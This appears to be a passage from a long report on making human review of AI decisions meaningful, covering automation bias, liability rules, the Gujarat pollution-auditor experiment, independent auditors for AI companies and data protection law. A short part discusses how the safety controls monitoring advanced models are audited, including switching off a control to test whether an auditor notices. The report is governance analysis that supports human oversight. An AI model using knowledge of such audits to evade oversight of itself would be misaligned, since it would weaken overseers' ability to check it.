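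A radiologist worried about lawsuits would therefore report anything the AI flags. A false alarm may lead to another scan and some anxiety for the patient, but it is less likely to end in court than a missed bleed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that patients and the health system pay for the extra tests.

These jurors read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Many malpractice cases also settle before a jury sees them. But doctors and hospitals settle with a possible verdict in mind, so even a rough idea of jurors' attitudes can influence how they work.

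### Answering for the result or for the work

Fear of blame can make people check more carefully, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag and followed its wrong instructions less often. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability with automation.

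Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation. Perhaps flying passengers had already made the pilots feel so responsible that an experimenter could add little. Careful pilots may also just be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

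The students were accountable for results, and in their task a careful person could usually find the right answer by checking other instruments. A benefits reviewer, however, can do everything properly and still be wrong. Of 10,000 drafts, careful reviewers leave 157 wrong decisions, including those they introduce themselves, and reviewers who only glance leave 270. One wrong decision is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, because reviewers who glance leave only 1.7 times as many as careful reviewers.

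The agency could instead hold reviewers accountable for how they reach a decision, asking which documents they opened and why they found a payslip convincing. This is fairer to a reviewer who was careful but unlucky, but it can lead reviewers to go through the steps for show.

Jurors seem to care about the reviewer's process. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The figure fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), a health-care news site, nobody yet knows whether reading the scan twice would also protect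 a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

The patient in this story suffered the same brain damage either way. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate than the others once the AI began to fail. A hospital that adopts double reading to avoid lawsuits might therefore protect its doctors but not its patients, so it should check whether the extra reading finds anything.

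### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where someone with little control takes the blame. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and Uber's later fatal crash in Tempe. In each case, public attention focused on the people at the controls, although the system's design had helped cause their mistakes.

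The benefits agency could easily create one. If it allowed only 30 seconds per draft, its reviewers would approve 270 wrong drafts a month, each under a reviewer's name. Managers could discipline the reviewer each time without ever having to discuss the time limit.

If reviewers are no longer held personally responsible, they lose a reason to check, and the person affected by the decision may lose their last chance of someone noticing a mistake.

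### Sharing liability with the AI's maker

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models this dilemma mathematically. A manufacturer decides how accurate to make an AI and sells it to a user. For example, the AI predicts whether a patient has a disease, and the user, a doctor, then decides how much effort to put into finding out whether treatment would help this patient. Treating a patient who doesn't have the disease causes harm. By law, the user pays a share α of the damages and the manufacturer pays the rest.

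The user keeps working until a little more effort costs as much as it saves in damages. With c for the damages and v for the chance that treatment would help a patient who has the disease, the saving is

α × chance the user thinks the AI is wrong × (1 − v) × c

Suppose the damages are £10,000, treatment would help half the patients who have the disease, and the AI's positive predictions are wrong 10% of the time. For a doctor who pays all the damages, finding out for certain whether the treatment could help is worth 10% × 50% × £10,000, or £500. This falls to £250 if the doctor thinks the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, and to £125 if they also pay only half the damages. A doctor who pays nothing has no financial reason to make any effort, which is the argument against removing responsibility altogether.

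In the model, when users know how accurate the AI is, the best rule is to make them pay all the damages when a decision is wrong. They then put in the right amount of effort. They will also pay less for a less accurate AI, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve it.

Users who overestimate the AI don't try hard enough, even if they pay all the damages. The manufacturer can also profit from their mistake by making the AI more or less accurate than it should be, depending on how users' beliefs change as the AI improves. Moving some liability to the manufacturer might correct this, but it directly reduces users' effort. In one case that Obidzinski and Oytana analyse, though, the manufacturer responds by making the AI less accurate, and users work harder because they trust it less. Sharing liability therefore helps only under certain conditions, which a court would find hard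 to verify.

The model assumes that there is a single manufacturer and that both sides can afford the damages. Most importantly for reviewers, it assumes the user is one person who buys the AI, does the checking and pays for mistakes. At the benefits agency, managers buy the system and set the time limit, and reviewers do the checking. A reviewer who is given six minutes per draft can't spend 20, however large the penalty for a mistake.

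### When workers stay responsible for what they delegate

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker in an organisation who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker remains responsible in every case. The organisation cares more than the worker does about success and less about the effort the task takes.

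The next table works through an example using the paper's default figures, for a worker of middling speed. The values are in arbitrary units.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to worker | Value to organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Gives it to the AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Gives it to the AI and checks well | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

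A worker who is good at spotting the AI's errors will check its output, which benefits both the worker and the organisation. If the worker is bad at it, checking isn't worth the effort, so they delegate the task to the AI without checking the result. This leaves the organisation worse off than before it had AI, even though the worker hasn't overestimated the AI or misjudged their own ability. A small difference in skill can be enough to move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

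Harsher penalties are a poor solution. In this example, the worker's loss from a failure would have to rise from 6 to 17 before someone who can't spot AI errors at all found working by hand as attractive as delegating. The job would then be worth less than nothing to them, so they might reasonably quit. Teaching them to recognise the AI's typical mistakes would help more, though some may never become good at it.

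### Dividing responsibility at the benefits agency

Many organisations ask for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI, which makes approving quicker as well as safer for the reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, cites advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that "the system said so" shouldn't count as a reason. The advice comes from a September 2026 opinion article, which also reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

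A one-minute note on each of the agency's 2,000 doubtful drafts would cost about £670 a month. Notes on only the 210 drafts that careful reviewers override would cost £70. The extra £600 is worth paying if the notes show whether reviewers looked at the file. A note such as "Draft appears correct" doesn't show this, so the agency should ask for a fact and its source, such as "net pay £412, payslip of 3 May", which a supervisor can check in seconds.

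The agency could also audit some approvals, not just overrides. But auditing 210 of the 1,790 approvals would raise the chance of discovering a wrong one only from 10% to about 21%. If a wrong override and a wrong approval brought equal blame, reviewers would still be safer approving a draft unless they were 83% sure it was wrong. Their instructions require them to override when they are 50% sure. For that to be no riskier than approving, a wrong override would have to bring only about a fifth as much blame as a wrong approval.

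A simpler solution is for the agency to promise not to discipline reviewers for a wrong override if they followed the current instructions and recorded a supporting fact from the file. The same promise should cover approvals, or reviewers may start overriding drafts to protect themselves. An honest mistake would then mainly affect the reviewer's bonus, which already counts a wrong refusal five times as heavily as a wrong payment. The agency should keep the £19 charge for a wrong reversal out of disciplinary records, where it could harm the reviewer far more than the loss of £19.

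Even when reviewers are protected, the senior reviewer should correct their wrong overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and benefits reviewers may be no better. A reviewer who makes many wrong overrides over several months may need training or different work. Whoever investigates a mistake should also know how often the AI is wrong in similar cases, since that information made mock jurors fairer to radiologists.

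The agency should pay for mistakes that result from the workload it sets. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that patients can already sue a hospital as well as the doctor who misused an AI's advice. If the benefits agency replaced careful checks of all 10,000 drafts with glances, it would save £18,333 a month and leave 113 more wrong decisions. Paying more than about £162 for each of those extra mistakes would wipe out the saving. But if only one in ten came to light, the agency would have to pay more than £1,620 for each one found. The agency should also record how much time reviewers had on the day of each decision, so that an appeal panel can tell whether a reviewer skipped the check or didn't have time to do it.

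## Choosing who appoints, pays and checks the reviewer

If the benefits agency's managers choose and pay the people who hear appeals and audit the managers' AI system, those people depend on the managers for their next contract. The strongest evidence on the effects of this dependence, and on how to reduce it, comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

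Since 1996, the more polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose its own auditor, agreed a price and paid the bill. The auditor visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and sent the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The High Court of Gujarat, which set up the system, had tried to keep auditors honest. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all admitted to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees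 ($480) for an audit. Taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking the measurements at all.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly split 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made these changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, so a factory could no longer drop an auditor who reported bad news.
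- **A central pool.** Auditors collected their fees from a common fund instead of from the factory.
- **A fixed fee.** Every audit paid 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges took a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

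Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system, which the auditors there didn't expect. Those auditors had reported that 7% of the factories were over the legal limit for dust from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

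Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at factories in the reformed group than at factories in the other group, so the reform didn't succeed just by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% for readings just above it. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11,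 although Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

### Which change did the work

The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Accuracy pay can't explain the whole effect, since auditors in that group were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before it began. It probably contributed, because the pollution they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay started, with no such jump in the other group. But a new audit year, with a new draw of auditors, started at the same time and may account for some of the jump.

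The repeat checks may have had an effect of their own, because auditors working under the old system became more accurate after a college had checked one of their factories. The higher fee would probably have achieved little alone, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, repeat checks would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency would still win them work.

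Gujarat's old safeguards failed. Auditors had to leave a factory after three years, but they still needed other factories to hire them. The threat of being struck off meant little while nobody repeated their measurements. An organisation that only rotated its reviewers would be adopting a rule Gujarat already had when 29% of readings were false.

The conflict of interest exists outside Gujarat, though Gujarat may be an extreme case. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one of which charged the companies it rated while the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

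### What carries over to AI

The benefits agency could copy most of the reform. The senior reviewer who confirms overrides may well report to the manager who bought the AI system, and that manager looks better when the AI turns out to be right. The agency's internal audit department could appoint the senior reviewers instead, pay them from its own budget and distribute the cases at random. Someone else could then decide a random fifth of those cases again. Careful reviewers override about 210 of the doubtful drafts each month, so a fifth is about 42 cases. Repeating them at half an hour each would cost £630 a month and reveal a senior reviewer who tends to side with the AI.

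This works because two people applying the eligibility rules to the same file should usually reach the same answer, just as two people measuring the same chimney should. Many audits of AI systems instead require judgement, and two honest auditors can disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair or a company's safety controls are adequate. If an auditor's pay depended on agreeing with a repeat check, the auditor would earn the most by guessing what the second auditor was likely to say.

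Some parts of such an audit do have measurable answers, such as how many women a hiring tool selects or how often a model complies with a fixed set of dangerous requests. A second team can repeat those measurements. For the rest, it may be possible to test the auditor by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. An AI company's board could have someone switch off one safety control in a test system and see whether the auditor notices. The board would then know more about its auditor than most clients do, although a good result would show only that the auditor can find faults of that kind.

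### Six ways to build in distrust

Laux's six principles for oversight bodies are based on a similar suspicion. They draw on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that people can trust democracies because democratic institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or selfish. Laux wrote the principles mainly for public bodies. The table gives an example of each for the benefits agency.

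| Principle | What the agency could do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Before buying an AI system, test whether reviewers can catch its mistakes, and publish a report | Delay, and perhaps false precision about goals such as fairness |
| Periodical mandates | Appoint auditors and senior reviewers for fixed terms | Newcomers know less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide important cases | More staff time, and groups can magnify their members' mistakes |
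| Limited competence, meaning limited powers | Put buying the AI, reviewing its drafts and auditing the reviews in separate departments | Each department needs its own experts |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants appeal and complain about careless review | Staff must explain to claimants how the review worked |
| Transparency | Publish time limits, catch rates and wrong reversals | Too much detail would help reviewers recognise planted errors |

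The principles come from political theory rather than experiments, and Laux expects them to correct bad incentives more reliably than a lack of skill. Rotation may even reduce skill, because each new auditor has to learn the agency's system. If that takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year term but only a twelfth of a three-year term. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are complicated. Around 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of company auditors, but the 2002 reform law left it out.

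Gujarat shows the risk of relying on the six principles alone, since its old system already had fixed terms and, on paper, accountability. Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could help, but this is more likely if the buyer wants to know the truth. Because the factories were the customers in Gujarat, fierce competition among auditors drove prices below the cost of an honest audit. None of the six principles directly settles who should pay, so the agency has to decide that separately.

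### Whether two reviewers are better than one

The most common form of collective decision is a check by a second person, which the EU's AI Act requires for some uses of biometric identification. Hospitals have long used such checks when nurses give medicine. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them. The second nurse checked independently in only 1% of those cases. In over 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by saying what the dose should be. Where the rules required double-checking, there was no clear link between doing it and fewer errors. There were too few independent checks to show whether independent checking works, but the study suggests that requiring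 a second person rarely produces an independent opinion.

Adding a second person doesn't seem to help catch an automated aid's errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, who used simulated flights in their accountability experiments, also compared two-person student crews with students working alone. The crews were just as likely as the lone students to miss problems the aid had failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions. A later simulator study found that professional crews made these errors too.

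One reason may be that people work less hard when they share a duty, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek found that people checked an automated system less when they knew somebody else was monitoring it.

Loafing can be a sensible response to how an employer pays. Suppose the agency pays both reviewers a bonus whenever either catches an error. If one catches 80% of errors, the other's careful check changes the result only for the remaining 20%. The bonus needed to make a careful check worthwhile for the second reviewer therefore rises from £87 to about £437. At £87, they would do better to glance at the draft and rely on their colleague. If both reasoned this way and caught only 10% of errors each, together they would catch 19%, compared with 80% for one careful reviewer. The agency should therefore pay and score each reviewer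 on the decision they recorded before seeing the other's.

### When votes help

Even two careful reviewers need a procedure for when they disagree. The table assumes that the agency sends all 10,000 drafts, 3% of them wrong, to careful reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated. Each corrected error again counts five times in the last column.

| Arrangement | Cost | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net benefit | Net benefit, errors count five times |
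|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | £20,000 | 240 | 97 | 143 | 1,103 |
| Two, and either can override | £40,000 | 288 | 193 | 95 | 1,247 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | £40,000 | 192 | 1 | 191 | 959 |
| Two, and a third settles disagreements | £40,600 | 269 | 3 | 266 | 1,341 |

With only two people, the agency has to choose between catching more errors and making fewer wrong reversals. A third person improves both, and adds little work because the first two disagree on only about 290 drafts. Laux similarly argues that two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining their judgements.

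It makes more sense to use a second reviewer and a tie-breaker only for the 2,000 doubtful drafts. They would remove about 40 more errors than one reviewer alone for an extra £4,200, or roughly £105 per error. Giving one reviewer 30 minutes per draft would cost £667 for each extra error corrected.

But reviewers' mistakes are usually related. The earlier example had 60 easy errors and 40 that each reviewer has an even chance of catching. A majority of three also has an even chance of catching each of the 40, so the catch rate stays at 80%. The extra reviewers would still prevent about 17 wrong reversals among the doubtful drafts, at around £240 each. If most reviewers miss a kind of error, a majority vote makes those errors even more likely to get through.

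Votes help most when each reviewer is right more often than not and they make mistakes for different reasons. The agency could pair someone who knows the benefit rules with someone who knows how the AI tends to fail, and have each vote without seeing the other's answer. A discussion afterwards might bring out a fact that one of them missed, but the agency should keep the first votes on record so it can tell who changed their mind and whether the new answer was better.

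### Outside auditors for AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord describes four layers of oversight. A company should have controls that monitor its most advanced models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

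*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies agreed in December to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of that month. Press accounts of the terms don't mention anyone except the company choosing or paying the auditor. If each company does choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement is the same as Gujarat's before the reform, but weaker in one respect, because Gujarat's factories had to meet limits set in law. The AI companies promise to have minimum *internal* standards in place by 31 January 2027, up to a month after they hire the auditors. Stan's (2026) list of deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* doesn't include one for the auditors to finish their work.

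Supporters see the layers of checking as a way to earn public trust. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to leave out the biggest risks and still issue a favourable report. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, meet minimum qualifications and submit to independent quality checks. Desai's company sells such audits and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The proposals are still reasonable, but they wouldn't stop an AI company from choosing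 and paying its own auditor.

How much an auditor may see seems to depend largely on the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It argues that outsiders need employee-like access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, some of which could help criminals or competitors. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

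More than 100 researchers and practitioners proposed stricter conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under their proposal, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. Each company should let in several organisations and encourage them to reveal where they disagree. Evaluators should disclose what access they had. By these standards, anyone relying on Accenture's findings would want to know how much other work it does for Anthropic.

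The ban on payment that depends on findings is hard to enforce, because even an auditor whose contract promises the same fee whatever they report has a reason to be lenient if they hope for another contract next year. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random removed most of that reason. The six AI companies could do something similar by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign evaluators for, say, three years. A second team could repeat a sample of the measurable tests.

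Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for AI than it was for audits in Gujarat. The study could draw on dozens of certified audit firms, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and a random draw from a very short list doesn't change much. Evaluators also need time to learn each company's systems, and companies might refuse to share their secrets with a team they hadn't chosen. Letting each company reject one or two names from the list might make the draw acceptable to them without letting them choose their own evaluator.

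Even after an honest audit, someone has to act on the findings. Gujarat's most polluting factories cut their pollution under a regulator that could shut off their electricity. Under the accord, by contrast, a bad report goes to a committee of the company's own board.

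## Meeting and enforcing the legal tests for real human review

The White House accord is voluntary, but data protection regulators in Europe can fine a company that leaves important decisions about people entirely to software. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for doing this to its drivers. The law is much less clear about how good a human review has to be.

### Uber's drivers and European data protection law

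Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them, or the person explicitly consents, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

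The article doesn't define "solely". Under joint guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators, human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the restriction harder to avoid by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides.

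Dutch courts have applied Article 22 to Uber with opposite results. Several drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud, and Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found the employees' review little more than symbolic.

The 2026 fine concerns different decisions, which Uber made between 2018 and 2022. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports a "complete absence of human intervention". Software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's yearly turnover. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed. According to Hennis's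 *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), the company says people are now involved in these decisions.

Nobody reviewed those decisions, so other companies can't learn from the fine how much review is enough. The 2023 ruling is more useful to them because the court considered more than whether a reviewer existed.

In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch data protection authority argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when necessary. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the draft also advised tracking how often reviewers reject the output, a figure that isn't very informative on its own. The final guidance, released in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy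 Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Organisations that commented on the draft asked whether the guidance would be binding.

A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land notes that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text.

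### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Britain has already rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

British organisations now have more choice over whether to involve a person meaningfully in a decision or automate it with safeguards. The safeguards are telling people about the decision, letting them comment on it, and letting them contest it and have a human intervene. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, confirms that employers can choose either option. The second option in effect replaces first-line review with second-line review. Stricter conditions apply to decisions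 that use sensitive information such as health records. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out that other laws may also require public bodies to provide human review.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it lets a minister specify cases that do or don't qualify. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November. In the meantime, the ICO's *Human review* indicates what the regulator's auditors look for. They expect reviewers to have a manageable caseload, adequate training, and enough independence to influence senior managers. They also expect a log of overrides with reasons, and a test plan that sets out the sample size and target accuracy. The page also suggests "mystery shopping", where the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input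 is meaningful.

In an older text, the ICO told organisations to give staff the "authority, incentives and support" to override an AI system. Regulators seldom mention incentives. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO also thought that employers must not penalise reviewers for overriding the system, and that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with it.

The last point could cause trouble for the benefits agency, whose careful reviewers approve more than 96% of drafts because most drafts are right. To show that its reviewers aren't rubber-stamping, the agency needs evidence that they opened the files and can catch errors.

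### The AI Act's delayed requirements

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. The last requirement is weak, because reviewers who know about this tendency can still do it.

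Under Article 26, the user must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 14 has one requirement that an inspector can check by counting. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Nurses working under similar rules almost never checked separately. The requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate.

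These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 or 26.

A public authority that starts using a system before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly first. A private employer with an unchanged older system may never have to comply, which gives it a reason to put off improvements.

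The July regulation also softened a duty already in force. Employers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level.

### California's two approaches

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. An insurer whose physicians signed such denials without opening the file, as former Cigna doctors described, would struggle to meet this requirement. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't stop insurers from ranking physicians by speed. It also wouldn't have helped most of naviHealth's patients, because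 they were in Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law governs.

The state's privacy regulator has written broader rules for businesses that automate decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the British Act's. The word "analyses" rules out signing unread files, but it's still unclear how much analysis is enough.

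### What the laws leave open

The table includes regulators' guidance where it adds something to the law.

| Law | Who reviews | Power | Time | Training | Proof | Pay or caseload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People the user assigns, and two for remote identification | Override or stop the system | Not mentioned | "Necessary" training | Maker's technical documents, user's logs | Neither |
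| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone competent (guidelines) | Change the decision (guidelines) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Organisation must be able to show it complies | Neither |
| UK data act | Someone "meaningfully" involved | Challenge the decision (guidance) | Enough for the task (guidance) | Adequate (guidance) | Override log and test plan (guidance) | Caseload and, in older guidance, incentives |
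| California, health insurers | Licensed physician or other qualified professional | Only they can deny care as medically unnecessary | Deadline for the decision, but no minimum | Competence in the clinical issue | Regulators can inspect the tool | Neither |
| California, automated decisions | Someone who can interpret the output | Make or change the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Nothing specific to the review | Neither |

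Almost every requirement in the table is a standard. An inspector can check the exceptions, such as two confirmations, a medical licence and six months of logs, without judging the quality of anyone's work. None of the five laws mentions reviewers' pay.

The most specific official advice on working conditions comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. It also recommends letting reviewers halt the system without fear of reprisal, planting errors, and recording how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. But the checklist is voluntary, and the EDPS warns that it isn't a formal test of compliance.

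Lawmakers had some reason to avoid exact numbers. Six minutes may be plenty for a simple benefits claim but far too little for a cancer diagnosis. Compliance with a rule requiring at least three minutes per case would be easy to check, but reviewers could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

Standards work well enough in extreme cases. An inspector hardly needs a legal definition to conclude that 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. The benefits agency's 30-second glance is harder to judge, because a reviewer might check one important fact in that time. Cautious companies may pay for more review than the law requires, and careless ones may argue that any review was reasonable. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations already apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently.

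Buying a system with a good compliance certificate isn't enough to meet the legal tests. Hennis, who writes for a training company, points out that under the GDPR the duty stays with the organisation that makes the decision, and a supplier's documents can't show that anyone at that organisation looked at the output.

### When the more accurate plan has no reviewer

The benefits agency's best plan was to check the 2,000 doubtful drafts and accept the other 8,000 without review. Those 8,000 decisions would probably count as solely automated under the law. A British agency could make them if it offered the required safeguards and met the stricter conditions for health information. An EU agency would normally need a national law that permits them.

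Glancing at all 8,000 decisions might not count as meaningful review. Checking them carefully would cost £16,000 a month and add more errors than it removed. A law that requires a human reviewer could therefore make the agency spend more and decide less accurately.

The agency could compromise by having someone check every refusal, which should include any decision to pay less than the person claimed. Suppose 3,000 of the 8,000 confident drafts are refusals. Checking them carefully would cost £6,000, correct about 18 wrong refusals and lead the agency to pay about 30 invalid claims. The agency believes a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong payment, and if so, the checks are worthwhile. The other 5,000 claimants would get their money automatically, and few would object.

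### Should the law require proof that review works?

Ben Green, who criticizes human oversight as a loophole, proposes that public bodies justify such oversight before relying on it. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human review it plans. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

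The economist Johannes Walter made a similar proposal in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Walter wanted a compulsory test for every high-risk use. In its simplest form, the test compares the results of human review with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Walter also recommends telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out. In an experiment by Walter and two colleagues, feedback on past decisions helped more people notice an algorithm's bias and improved their decisions on average. Explaining the algorithm also helped more people notice the bias, but it didn't improve their decisions on average.

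Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether. This overstates the disagreement, since Green would allow it where evidence supports it.

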